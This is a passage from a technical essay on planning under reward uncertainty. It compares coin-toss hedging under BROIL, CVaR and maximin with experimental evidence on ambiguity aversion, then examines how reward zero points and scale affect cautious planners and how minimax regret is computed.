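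Suppose the probability of R2 could be anything from 0 to 1. If it is fixed before the toss, each scenario contains a single prior and the coin is worth 0.5. If it is chosen freely after the toss, a single scenario contains every prior and the coin is worth 0. In an intermediate case, the only thing fixed before the toss is whether the probability is below or above one half. In the "below" scenario, A's expected return is at least 0.5 but B's may be 0, so the coin is worth 0.25. The "above" scenario gives the same value with A and B exchanged.

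More generally, if each scenario narrows the probability of R2 to a range of width w before the toss, the coin is worth (1 − w)/2, and it beats C if w < 0.2. Saito's formula, for δ between 0 and 1, is the special case in which each scenario leaves open a share 1 − δ of the original uncertainty, so its condition δ > 0.8 matches w < 0.2.

### A reason to avoid tossing

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that an ambiguity-averse person may dislike tossing a coin between two actions even when they are equally good. Their example is a person who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing. A bet that Athens will reach 20°C depends on one unfamiliar temperature, while a toss between that bet and a similar one on Beijing depends on two. The person also still has an ambiguous bet whichever way the coin lands.

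In their model, the person can narrow the set of priors, for instance by thinking harder, but pays a cost c(M) for each set M. A random choice is worth

V = max over sets M of [average over the toss of (min over priors q in M of the chosen action's expected return) − c(M)].

The person can choose the set that best suits a single action, but must use the same set for both actions in a toss. A toss can therefore never be worth more than the best single action.

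One of their numerical examples fits A and B exactly. Suppose the person can adopt, at no cost, any range of width 0.5 for the probability of R2. When evaluating A, the person adopts the range from 0 to 0.5, and when evaluating B, the range from 0.5 to 1, so each is worth at least 0.5. The coin has to be evaluated under a single range, and any such range gives it only 0.25. The person therefore chooses A or B outright, and ranks C next and the coin last.

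This is a plausible description of people but a weaker argument about planners. A program that evaluates every policy on the same 2,000 sampled rewards has no more difficulty evaluating a mixture than a single action. There is also no reason for it to adopt whichever beliefs make an action look best. Akita and Nakamura also make an argument that would apply to a program. They argue that preferring a toss between two actions to a better single action leads to a conflict once the coin has landed. Eichberger and colleagues likewise show that dynamic consistency, which roughly means keeping to earlier plans as information arrives, implies indifference to tosses that come before the uncertainty is resolved.

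### A reward that is already fixed

In reward planning, the true reward is usually fixed before the agent acts. A designer who wants the robot to keep out of lava wants this however the robot's coin lands. In Ke and Zhang's terms, nature chooses before the agent moves, so each scenario contains a single prior. Their formula then becomes maxmin expected utility applied after averaging over the toss. This is the same as BROIL at λ = 0 if the priors are those that CVaR allows.

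The implication of Saito's model is less clear because it depends on when a state counts as realised. If the reward is realised when the designer forms the intention, the toss comes afterwards and is a full hedge for any δ. If it is realised only when the agent finds out, the toss comes first and the coin is worth 0.5δ. Saito's urn example fits both readings, because the player draws the ball and sees it at the same time. Baillon and colleagues take both Saito's and Ke and Zhang's arguments to imply that a toss is useless if the experimenter fills the bag afterwards. This suggests that what matters is when the contents become fixed, and a reward the designer already has in mind is like a bag filled before the toss.

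For the two-reward example, with every distribution over R1 and R2 in the set of priors, the models give these results:

| Model | Value of the coin | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of order (Raiffa) | 0.5 | Coin |
| Ke and Zhang, reward fixed before the toss | 0.5 | Coin |
| Saito, state realised when the reward is fixed | 0.5 | Coin |
| Saito, state realised when the agent learns it | 0.5δ | Coin if δ > 0.8, otherwise C |
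| Monet and Vergopoulos, coin settled first | 0 | C |
| Akita and Nakamura | At most that of the best single action | Never needs the coin |

The case for the coin is weaker when people form their wishes only after they see what the agent has done. Suppose a client who has asked for a logo has no fixed taste and tends to notice whatever the finished design lacks, so they want a detailed logo after seeing a plain one, and vice versa. Tossing a coin between the two designs does not help, because the client's wish depends on the result. The agent should choose an acceptable compromise, like C, if it has one.

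## Keeping to a random choice, and what it does in a single case

Suppose the agent in the two-reward example tosses the coin and it selects A. Under BROIL with α = 0.5 and λ = 0, the toss was worth 0.5, but A alone is worth 0. The agent would now rather take C, which is worth 0.4, and would most prefer to toss again. It would be in the same position if the next toss selected B, so its own rule never gives it a reason to act on the result of a toss.

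An agent that foresees this cannot count on the 0.5. If it will take C however the coin lands, the plan to toss is worth only 0.4. Giving more weight to the average return helps a little. At λ = 0.9, A alone is worth 0.45, so an agent allowed only one toss will keep to A instead of switching to C, although it would still prefer to toss again.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, shows that the same trouble arises under any rule that ranks a mixture strictly above one of its parts. Someone who maximises expected utility avoids it, because they toss a coin only between equally good options and so are content with either result. In an example close to reward uncertainty, a traveller does not know how to weigh career against family. The later flight may make him miss a talk, and the earlier one means losing a morning at home. Each flight is worth 0 under one extreme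 weighting, but a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 under every weighting. The traveller would rather have a friend toss the coin and not tell him the result. He is avoiding information about his own action, whereas the BROIL planner in section 5 refused free information about the reward.

### Binding the agent, or refusing to toss

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who made it will later want to depart from it. Delage and colleagues find this problem in their example from section 6, in which a manager does best by choosing at random between projects 1 and 4. Project 2 has a lower risk than either of them alone, so the manager would switch to it after the draw.

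Delage and colleagues trace the problem to the economist Robert Strotz, who showed in the 1950s that people who do not discount the future at a constant rate will want to abandon their own plans, even when nothing is uncertain. Strotz proposed that people bind themselves in advance. The manager could let a third party carry out the lottery, sign a contract that penalises departing from the plan, or announce the plan publicly, putting their reputation at stake.

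A program is easier to hold to a random choice than a manager is. If it solves BROIL's linear programme once, draws an action and sends it straight to the motors, it cannot reconsider. But a robot that replans at every step can. Suppose A and B are jobs at opposite ends of a road, and the robot has gone a few steps towards A. When it replans, A alone is still worth 0, so it may turn back to toss again or to do C instead. It could use up its whole battery going back and forth along the road. To prevent this, the designer has to store the result of the toss and make the planner treat it as fixed.

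In a 1989 article on dynamic consistency, the economist Mark Machina defended people who keep to such plans without being bound. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. The daughter wins. The son then asks for another toss, since his mother prefers a toss to giving the treat to his sister. She can reply that he has had his chance. Machina thinks it is a mistake to evaluate the rest of a plan as if the risks already borne had never existed. Zollman discusses a similar father, who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert, and thinks the difficulty remains, because the father still treats his children unequally once the coin has landed, and the one who lost can object.

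The mother's reply is less convincing when the agent gives it. Her son did have a chance at the treat, and fairness may require no more than that. But if R2 is the true reward and the coin selected A, the return is 0, and the designer does not benefit from the 1 that B would have returned. An agent that keeps to the plan for Machina's reason also resembles the player in section 5 who lets a lost side bet determine a later choice.

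The agent can also rule out random choices from the start. It then chooses C, and its guaranteed average return is 0.1 lower. It also can't use the linear programme, which relies on mixing deterministic policies freely. Delage and colleagues would not argue against someone who rejects any criterion that favours randomising. But they point out that academics and practitioners routinely use such criteria, and that someone who never randomises may do worse than necessary by them. Whether this is a real loss depends on whether the criterion measures what the person cares about.

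### One toss or many

An agent that has to choose between A and B many times, without seeing its rewards, can toss a coin once and keep to the result, or toss again each time. Either way, it takes each action half the time on average, so the occupancy measure and the expected return are the same, and the two plans are equivalent in BROIL's linear programme. The actual outcomes can be very different. The table shows the undiscounted results of tossing each time, which are the same under R1 and R2.

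| Number of choices | Chance of earning less than C would | Average return per choice in the worse half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.46 |

If the agent tosses once and keeps to the result, the first row applies however many choices there are.

Fresh tosses can also increase the spread. Suppose the agent chooses twice, and a single toss decides whether it does A and then B, or B and then A. The total is 1 whichever reward is true and however the coin lands. If the agent tosses afresh for each choice, the occupancies are the same, but half the time the total is 0 or 2. Replacing a lottery over whole policies with a stationary policy, as in section 3, can therefore make a single run more or less predictable.

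A fresh toss at each step is also easier to keep to than a single toss. An agent that has tossed once and must now do A forever has a plan worth 0, and it will want to abandon that plan at every later step. An agent that tosses each time will still prefer to toss at the next step, so it is tempted to deviate only between a toss and the action.

Over many small choices, then, the agent comes close to the average that BROIL calculates for it. But an agent that can remember its last choice can do this without flipping a coin, by alternating between A and B, as in section 4.

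### A single irreversible choice

Suppose a robot can cross either of two unfamiliar terrains or take a long detour that avoids both. One terrain will destroy it, and each is equally likely to be the lethal one. Destruction is worth −100, a safe crossing 0 and the detour −60. This is the two-reward example on a different scale, with the detour in place of C. Choosing a terrain by coin toss has an average return of −50 under both candidate rewards, so BROIL with α = 0.5 and λ = 0 selects the coin toss.

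The robot then has a one-half chance of being destroyed, the same as if it simply picked a terrain. The toss only makes that chance independent of the posterior. If the first terrain is in fact lethal with probability 0.9, a robot that picks it has a 90 per cent chance of destruction and one that picks the second has a 10 per cent chance, while one that tosses the coin still has a 50 per cent chance. The toss therefore protects against being wrong about the odds but does not make any crossing safer.

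Zollman describes a problem, known as Death in Damascus, in which tossing a coin does save lives. A traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and an oracle who predicts the choice sends death to the same city, so the traveller is certain to die in either. If the oracle can foresee that the traveller will toss a coin but not how it will land, tossing raises the chance of survival to one half. The robot's problem is different because its choice doesn't affect which terrain is lethal. But a worst-case planner scores each crossing at −100, as if the terrain the robot picked were always the lethal one, so by comparison the coin appears to save the robot half the time.

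A defender of BROIL can reply that the problem lies in the values assigned to the outcomes. If destruction is worth −100 and the detour −60, then an even chance of destruction is worth −50, which is better than the detour, and an agent that maximises the average return would also cross. Someone who would rather take the detour should give destruction a lower value. At −1,000, the coin toss is worth −500 and the robot takes the detour. This reply is correct, and it may be enough if the designer's numbers are meant to express how much risk is acceptable, but not if the designer means them literally, for example as repair costs, and relies on the planner's caution to account for the risk.

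The coin is more useful when many robots face the same choice. If a company sends all 1,000 of its robots across the first terrain, it loses either all of them or none. If each robot tosses its own coin, the company will lose about 500, and almost certainly between 450 and 550. This hedges the company's risk, although each robot is no more likely to survive. The company could get the same protection by sending exactly half the robots each way.

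### An objective that counts actual outcomes

One alternative to BROIL's order of averaging is to apply CVaR jointly to tosses and rewards, but a coin is then never better than the best single action (section 6). A less drastic change uses two levels of caution. For each candidate reward, the planner takes the CVaR, at level β, of the possible returns, counting both its own tosses and chance in the environment. It then applies CVaR at level α to these values across the candidates. BROIL is the special case β = 0.

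For a single toss between A and B, the inner value is the same under both rewards. It is

(0.5 − β) / (1 − β)

for β up to one half, and 0 above that. The coin therefore beats C only if β is below 1/6. In the lethal-terrain example, the robot would take the detour at any higher β, with no change to the value of destruction.

The coin becomes acceptable again if the choice is repeated often enough, with a fresh toss each time. At β = 0.5 the inner value is the average of the worse half of cases (the last column of the table above). Over 10 choices, fresh tosses give 0.38 per choice, so the planner prefers C. From 16 choices onwards, it prefers tossing. A single toss that settles all the choices is worth 0 however many there are. The new objective therefore distinguishes between fresh tosses and a single toss, which BROIL treats as identical.

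This makes planning harder. The occupancy measure determines the average return but not the spread of returns, as the plan that does A and B once each shows. The planner can therefore no longer solve a linear programme over occupancies, and may have to track what it has already earned to decide what to do next. The user also has to choose another number. However, a β above zero narrows the gap in section 5 between the icy path and the unfamiliar patch.

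### Do ambiguity-averse people want the coin?

Many theories of ambiguity aversion define it as a taste for mixtures, so people who avoid unknown odds should welcome a coin toss that removes them. Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, tested this with 90 subjects in Mannheim, 88 of whom gave usable answers. One urn held ten white and ten yellow balls, and another held 20 balls in an unknown mixture. Subjects put a value on tickets that paid out if a ball of a stated colour was drawn, and on a "chameleon ticket", for which a coin toss decided whether it was a bet on white or on yellow from the unknown urn.

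About 55 per cent of subjects were averse to the unknown urn. The clearest test comes from the 35 of them who valued white and yellow equally. Only 6 valued the chameleon ticket more than a plain one, while 17 were indifferent and 12 valued it less. Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that the subjects who disliked the coin may have wanted to know their colour, found the ticket complicated or resented the loss of control.

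Baillon and colleagues object to the experiment's payment scheme. Dominiak and Schnedler paid out on every decision, so a subject who considered all the bets together already had bets on both colours and had nothing left to hedge with the coin. The stakes were also only ten cents a ticket.

In their own experiment, Baillon and colleagues tested for hedging without asking about the coin directly. They gave 434 subjects a choice between a bag with one red and one blue chip, which paid €10 for the right colour, and a bag with two chips of unknown colours, which paid €10.20. One group made a single choice. The others chose once for each colour, and a random draw determined which choice counted. For them, betting on the unknown bag both times gave an even chance of winning whatever it contained, as Raiffa's coin does. In the single-choice group, 50 per cent preferred the known bag despite its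 lower prize, compared with between 25 and 29 per cent in the others. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects therefore behaved as if they used the hedge.

It made no difference whether the random draw came before or after the experimenters put the chips in the unknown bag. In a follow-up with 215 subjects, they filled the bag after the draw, when the theories of Saito and of Ke and Zhang imply that the draw is useless. The share of subjects who strictly preferred the known bag was still 11 percentage points lower than in the groups with a single choice, though a gap of that size could be chance. Baillon and colleagues also looked for signs that subjects tossed a coin in their heads and found none. They acknowledge that some subjects may have followed a simple rule of thumb instead of deliberately hedging.

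Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, examined what people choose after hearing arguments for and against tossing a coin. Each subject made one bet for $10. A bet on white had exactly a 49 per cent chance of winning. Bets on green or yellow depended on a draw from a box of 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Some subjects could also let a coin toss choose between green and yellow. A participant tossed the coin after the draw, and subjects were guaranteed that nobody could go back on the result. Before choosing, some subjects watched a video explaining that the coin toss wins half the time whichever ball is drawn, a video pointing out that the odds are unknown again once the coin has landed, or both.

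| Videos | White, no coin offered | White, coin offered | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| For the coin | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Against the coin | – | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The table covers 364 choices, each by a different person. The videos contained no new facts about the bets, so Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many subjects had not fully understood the problem at first. After both videos, more than half of those without the coin option bet on white, compared with 23 per cent of those who had it. This suggests that many people want the hedge but cannot create it for themselves, perhaps because they do not trust themselves to follow an imagined coin toss. The choice of the 23 per cent who still bet on white contradicts every standard theory of ambiguity aversion, although it cost them only ten cents on average.

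*Hedging Against Ambiguity?* (2023) reports that people who are more averse to ambiguity are more likely to randomise, which fits the theory. But in the same experiment, neither widening the range of possible probabilities nor changing how the ambiguous options were related affected how often people randomised, which does not fit. People who randomise just as readily when the options fail together are probably not doing it to hedge. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen likewise found that a sizable fraction of people mix their choices even when one option is plainly better.

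### What the experiments mean for an artificial agent

These results indicate that the designer of an agent that acts for a particular person, and should respect that person's attitude to risk, cannot infer a liking for coin tosses from a dislike of unknown odds. The designer would have to ask about each separately. The person's answers may also change after an explanation, as they did for many of Kuzmics and colleagues' subjects.

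We can learn much less from these experiments about how an agent should choose when nobody's tastes determine the answer, partly because people make mistakes that a program need not copy. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, 55 per cent of a representative sample of 708 Americans preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had the better chance of winning. Some apparent ambiguity aversion may also be a sensible response to the laboratory. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen notes that in a typical experiment someone other than the subject knows the odds, and people have good reason to avoid betting against the better informed. When Chen removed this difference in knowledge, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. A robot's designer also knows more about the reward than the robot does, but has no interest in making it lose.

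Kuzmics and colleagues call a choice normatively appealing if the person still makes it after thorough reflection. By that standard, their results give some support to choosing by coin toss, at least for people who can have someone else carry out the toss. But their subjects were reflecting on a ten-dollar bet, and might decide differently if the choice could kill someone.

### Explaining a random decision

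Even a sound hedge can be hard to defend to the person it affects. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases. Each disease has a drug that cures it but does nothing for the other, and a third drug helps somewhat with both. A hospital that tosses a coin between the two specific drugs for every such patient will cure about half of them, whichever disease is more common. For the hospital, this is like the many small choices above. But the patient has only one illness, and if the drug fails, the doctor's only reason for choosing it over the other is the coin toss. A doctor who prescribes the third drug can at least explain the choice by the patient's own condition.

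People accept random decisions in some parts of medicine. Zollman mentions scarce treatments, where a lottery can be the fairest way to choose between people with equal claims. In clinical trials, a scientist who assigns treatments at random can convince a sceptical colleague that she did not put the healthiest patients in the group she favoured. Neither reason applies to the patient with two possible diseases, because all three drugs are available and nobody suspects the doctor of favouring one.

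Randomisation also makes a decision harder to check. Someone who sees only that the system chose the first drug cannot tell whether it followed its policy or made an error, since the policy allows either drug. The hospital would need to record the probabilities before each choice, and then the random number used. An inspector could then confirm that the system had followed its policy, but the patient would still be right to ask why it chose at random when a drug that helps with both diseases was available.

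## How the zero point and scale of rewards change what counts as cautious

In the two-reward example, the coin has the best worst case partly because A and B both return 0 when they fail. Suppose we add 1 to every return under R2. A now returns 1 under both rewards, B returns 0 under R1 and 2 under R2, and C returns 0.4 and 1.4. The differences between the actions under each reward don't change, but a maximin planner now chooses A, which guarantees 1, while the coin guarantees only 0.5. If we add 1 under R1 instead, the planner chooses B.

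Suppose we add a constant cᵢ to every return under candidate reward i. Every policy's average return rises by the same amount, Σ pᵢcᵢ, so a planner that maximises the average makes the same choice as before. But the worst case, min (xᵢ + cᵢ), may now fall under a different reward, which can change how policies rank. CVaR rankings can also change, because the constants affect which rewards are in the tail.

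This matters because the evidence does not fix the constants. As section 1 explained, potential shaping shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount and does not affect an expert's behaviour. Each sampled reward can therefore have its own constant, which no demonstration would reveal. Similarly, in inverse reward design, shifting all the features by a vector φ₀ leaves the posterior unchanged but adds w · φ₀ to the returns, a different amount for each sampled w.

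The constant has to be added to the total return. If a task ends when the robot reaches an exit, adding a constant to every step rewards or penalises lingering, and even a planner that maximises average return may then change its plan.

### An action set to zero

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. Subtracting one action's features from both makes that action return 0 under every sampled reward. A maximin planner then chooses the other action only if it is better under every sample. They call this clearly undesirable, because the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary.

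In the original two-reward example, a planner limited to single actions chooses whichever of the three actions is set as the zero point. Relative to C, A returns 0.6 and −0.4, and B returns the same values in reverse, so the planner chooses C. Relative to A, C returns −0.6 and 0.4 and B returns −1 and 1, so it chooses A. By symmetry, it chooses B when B is the zero. Randomising helps only when C is the zero, because a fair coin flip between A and B returns 0.1 more than C under both rewards. When A or B is the zero, no other policy is chosen over it, because each is the best action under one of the rewards.

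Sampling more rewards makes the zero action even harder to displace. An alternative that is better with posterior probability 0.99 has a 37 per cent chance of being better under all of 100 sampled rewards, and practically no chance of being better under all of 2,000. CVaR is less strict, because the alternative only has to be better on average over the worst part of the distribution.

### Three reference points

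Since a worst-case planner needs some zero, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one deliberately.

- **Initial state.** The features of the starting state are set to zero. When the sampled rewards disagree strongly about everything else, the robot stays where it is, or tries to.
- **Training feature counts.** The planner subtracts the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training. The robot then tries to reproduce those features.
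- **Log normalising constant.** For each sampled w, the planner subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(w · φ(ξ)) over all trajectories ξ. The result is the log probability that a maximum-entropy expert with that reward would follow the trajectory, so the robot looks for a trajectory that is reasonably probable under every sample.

Suppose a robot can wait, cross an unfamiliar patch or take a familiar route. It has sampled two reward functions, and its training behaviour earned 5 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The last three columns show each option's worst case relative to each reference point.

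| Option | First reward | Second reward | Initial state | Training | Log constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −4.3 |
| Unfamiliar patch | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| Familiar route | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.1 |

The robot waits if its reference is the initial state, and takes the familiar route if it uses either of the others. If that route is blocked, the robot crosses the unfamiliar patch under the training reference, because waiting would give up the 5 that it earned in training under the first reward. The planner counts this shortfall even though nothing on the new map can earn 5. The robot also crosses the patch under the log constant, when that is recalculated without the familiar route.

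The training reference did best in Lavaland (section 2), but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice of reference point to depend on the situation. The blocked route is one example. In their comparison, the choice of reference point mattered substantially, but the choice between the per-step and trajectory-wide minimums mattered more.

### Scale

Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves its optimal policy unchanged, but unlike adding a constant, it can change the choice of a planner that maximises the average. Suppose we double the returns under R2, so that A returns 1 under R1 and 0 under R2, while B returns 0 and 2. The planner that maximises the average was indifferent between A and B but now takes B. A maximin planner now takes A with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2.

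Planners therefore need a convention for the size of a reward. Brown and colleagues scale each sampled set of feature weights so that the squares of the weights sum to 1. They justify this by saying that scaling does not affect the optimal policy. This is true for any single reward, but the average and CVaR combine returns from different rewards, so the choice of scale can change which policy is optimal.

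For example, suppose one candidate has weights (1, 0), so it values only the first of two features, and the other has weights (k, k), so it values both equally. Action A has features (1, −1) and action B has features (0, 2). A returns 1 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, while B returns 0 and 2k. The maximin planner takes A with probability 2k / (1 + 2k).

| Convention | k | Probability of A |
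|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Squared weights sum to 1 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Largest weight is 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The units of the features matter too. Measuring a distance in metres instead of kilometres divides its weight by 1,000, which changes how much the convention rescales each candidate.

The Boltzmann model gives some information about scale, because an expert makes fewer mistakes when the rewards are larger in scale. If an expert chooses between A and B ten times and takes A every time, then at β = 1 this result is about six times as probable when A is better by 2 as when it is better by 1. But the model depends only on β times the reward, so the same demonstrations could come from someone with more at stake or from someone who is more careful. We can separate these explanations only by fixing β, which means assuming how careful the expert is.

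A planner could instead rescale every reward so that the worst available policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. This would restore the fair coin in the example with doubled returns, but it would also discard any real difference in how much the choice matters under each reward. If the wrong choice between A and B causes a minute's delay under R1 and a broken arm under R2, the two rewards should not count equally.

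### Measuring against the demonstrator

BROIL's baseline regret, from section 3, uses the demonstrator as its reference point:

X = u · R − u_E · R,

where u_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. With only a few demonstrations, Brown and colleagues estimate the second term from the average feature totals of the demonstrated paths. The baseline is a constant for each reward, so it makes no difference at λ = 1, when the planner maximises the average.

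At λ = 0, the choice of zero point explains why two policies differ in BROIL's gridworld of red and white cells. The policy from the plain objective took a short cut through a red cell, while the policy from baseline regret avoided red cells. Suppose the short cut crosses one red cell, the long way crosses six white cells, and the demonstrator crossed five white cells. Under one sampled reward, each white cell gives −1 and each red cell gives −2. Under another, white cells give 0 and red cells give −4.

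| Route | White 1, red 2 | White 0, red 4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Long way | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Short cut minus demonstrator | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| Long way minus demonstrator | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With direct returns, the main danger is a large penalty for white cells, so the planner takes the short cut through red cells. When returns are measured relative to the demonstrator's, most of the white-cell penalty cancels because the demonstrator crossed white cells too. The penalty for red cells remains, because the demonstrator never entered one, so the planner goes the long way.

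Brown and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They found that the returns of the baseline-regret policy followed the demonstrator's more closely across the posterior, while those of the plain policy varied less from one reward to another. They also cite work suggesting that regret is the better objective when a good baseline is available. A demonstrator may have avoided red cells deliberately, or there may have been none on the way. The baseline is the same in both cases, although the posterior partly reflects the difference.

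### Minimax regret

A demonstrator is a poor reference point if the demonstrations are bad, and a planner working from a person's answers to questions may have no demonstrator at all. Minimax regret compares the policy with the best one available under each reward. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it in three stages, for a set of possible rewards with no probabilities attached:

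1. The regret of a policy u under a reward R is the best achievable return under R minus u · R.
2. The maximum regret of u is its largest regret over all the rewards in the set.
3. The minimax-regret policy is the one whose maximum regret is smallest.

If this smallest maximum regret is δ, no other policy can outperform the chosen one by more than δ, whichever reward in the set is true. Adding a constant to a reward changes the policy's return and the best achievable return equally, so regret stays the same. Rescaling one of the rewards still changes the result.

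In the example with doubled returns and without C, A returns 1 under R1 and 0 under R2, and B returns 0 and 2. If the planner takes A with probability a, its returns are a and 2(1 − a). Maximin makes these equal, which gives a = 2/3 and a return of 2/3 under either reward. The best achievable returns are 1 and 2, so the regrets are 1 − a and 2a. Minimax regret makes these equal, which gives a = 1/3 and a regret of 2/3 under either reward.

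Both planners hedge, but in opposite proportions. The maximin planner favours A because A's reward is smaller, so A needs more probability to make the expected returns under R1 and R2 equal. The minimax-regret planner favours B because missing B's return of 2 causes more regret than missing A's return of 1. The maximin policy's regrets are 1/3 under R1 and 4/3 under R2, the same values as the minimax-regret policy's returns.

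Other reference points produce other proportions. If the planner subtracts c₁ from the returns under R1 and c₂ from those under R2, then making the results equal gives

a = (2 + c₁ − c₂) / 3,

as long as this is between 0 and 1.

| What the planner subtracts | c₁ | c₂ | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (maximin) | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Return of A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Return of B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
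| Return of a fair coin | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Log normalising constant | 1.31 | 2.13 | 0.40 |
| Best achievable return (minimax regret) | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

If the planner measures returns against a demonstrator who takes A with probability q, the formula gives a = q. Baseline regret leads to the demonstrator's own probabilities in this example because no policy does better than the demonstrator under both rewards. The log constant gives a result close to minimax regret because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed version of the largest term. Multiplying all the returns by a large number would make the two resulting policies almost the same.

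Minimax regret is arbitrary in its own way, because adding an option that the planner rejects can change its choice among the others. This never happens under maximin. If the planner can choose only single actions, A has a maximum regret of 2 and B has a maximum regret of 1, so the planner chooses B. Adding an action D that returns 3 under R1 and −1 under R2 raises B's maximum regret to 3 and leaves A's at 2. D's maximum regret is also 3, so the planner switches to A.

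As with the baselines in section 4, the planner may still need to randomise when the rewards for different actions vary independently. Suppose A is worth 0 or 1 and B is worth 0 or 2, in any combination. The worst regrets are still 1 − a and 2a, so the best policy takes A with probability 1/3. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a method it describes as exact and states that deterministic policies are enough in such problems. The example above contradicts that statement, and the 2023 version of the paper includes a corrigendum describing an error in the original.

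### Computing minimax regret

With a finite sample of rewards, minimax regret takes little more work than BROIL's linear programme. The planner first solves an ordinary planning problem for each reward Rᵢ to find the best achievable return Vᵢ. It then finds the occupancy measure u that minimises the maximum regret δ, subject to Vᵢ − u · Rᵢ ≤ δ for every i.

The problem is harder when inequalities define the set of rewards, as when the planner knows only that each reward lies in some interval. The largest regret always occurs at a corner of the set, but a set defined by 50 intervals has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. A maximin planner doesn't have to list them because finding the worst reward for a fixed policy is a linear problem. To find the largest regret, the planner must search for a reward and a rival policy together, and the return is their product. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain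 MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) cites a proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard.

The 2009 method starts with a few pairs, each containing a reward function and a rival policy, and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. It then searches for the pair that gives this policy the most regret, adds it to the list and repeats until no pair gives more regret than the maximum for those already listed. The search takes most of the time and uses a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Exact solutions were feasible only for small problems, but relaxing these variables to fractions was much faster and gave an average error well under 10 per cent.

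The 2010 paper speeds up the search by using nondominated policies, which are optimal for at least one reward in the set. The rival policy is always one of these, so the planner can solve a small linear programme for each. In the original two-reward example with all blends of R1 and R2 in the set, A and B are nondominated, while C is dominated because A or B is better under every blend. On small random problems, the 2010 method took roughly a tenth as long as the 2009 method. An earlier linear programme by Xu and Mannor, which optimises a random mixture of nondominated policies directly, took more than 100 seconds once there were over 1,000 of them.

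The number of nondominated policies depends mainly on how many parameters describe the reward. With two parameters, the average number of these policies rose only from 3.5 to 11 as the number of states grew from 4 to 64. With 64 states, it rose from 2 to about 6,100 as the number of parameters grew from two to eight, and finding them all took over 22 hours on average.

A small subset of policies is often enough. If the subset always contains a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible, the resulting plan has a maximum regret within 2ε of the minimum. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, about 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. Finding these policies in advance took less than two hours, and computing a plan then took under 0.4 seconds.

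The algorithm in Oh and Kim's *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) finds nondominated policies by moving between neighbouring regions of the reward space, each with a single optimal policy. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of policies. On problems with 64 states and about 10,700 nondominated policies, an approximate version came within 1 per cent of the minimax regret in 33 seconds, while the 2010 algorithm had not done so after 20 minutes. The faster method kept far more policies because it could not pick out the most useful ones.

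### Asking only about what affects the plan

Regan and Boutilier developed these methods for asking people about rewards. In their experiments, a simulated user answered whether the reward for an action in a state was at least a given number. One strategy halved the widest remaining interval each time. Another prioritized rewards that the current plan, or the rival policy with the most regret, would collect often.

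In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the minimax-regret planner with the second strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total length, compared with 16 per cent when it always halved the widest interval. Most of the uncertainty did not affect which plan was best. A maximin planner that used its own plan to choose questions did worse. Its questions were less informative, so after the first few it had a lower worst-case return than the minimax-regret planner, although worst-case return is what it maximises.

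*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) applies the approach to a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. Caregivers have to supply 12 numbers for the values of completing the task, delays and intrusive prompts. The planner stored fewer than 5 per cent of the nondominated policies. When this selection was fixed, the bound on the planner's regret stopped falling at about 18 per cent of its initial level. When the planner spent ten seconds after each question dropping policies that the answers had ruled out and adding new ones, it found the optimal policy after about 60 questions.

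### Constants in economic theory

Economists have studied the same issue. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) uses axioms to examine rules for choice under uncertainty. One axiom, column linearity, requires that adding a constant to every option's payoff in one state should not change the ranking of the options. Expected return and minimax regret satisfy it, but maximin does not.

Maxmin expected utility, section 5's rule of valuing each bet at its lowest expected utility over a set of priors, ranks bets the same way if the same constant is added in every state, because every bet's value changes by that constant. Adding a constant that varies with the state can change the ranking. This makes sense in economics, because someone who already stands to gain if R2 is true has less need to guard against losses under R2. But when a sampled reward carries an arbitrary constant, nobody receives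 the extra return, so the planner responds to protection that does not exist.

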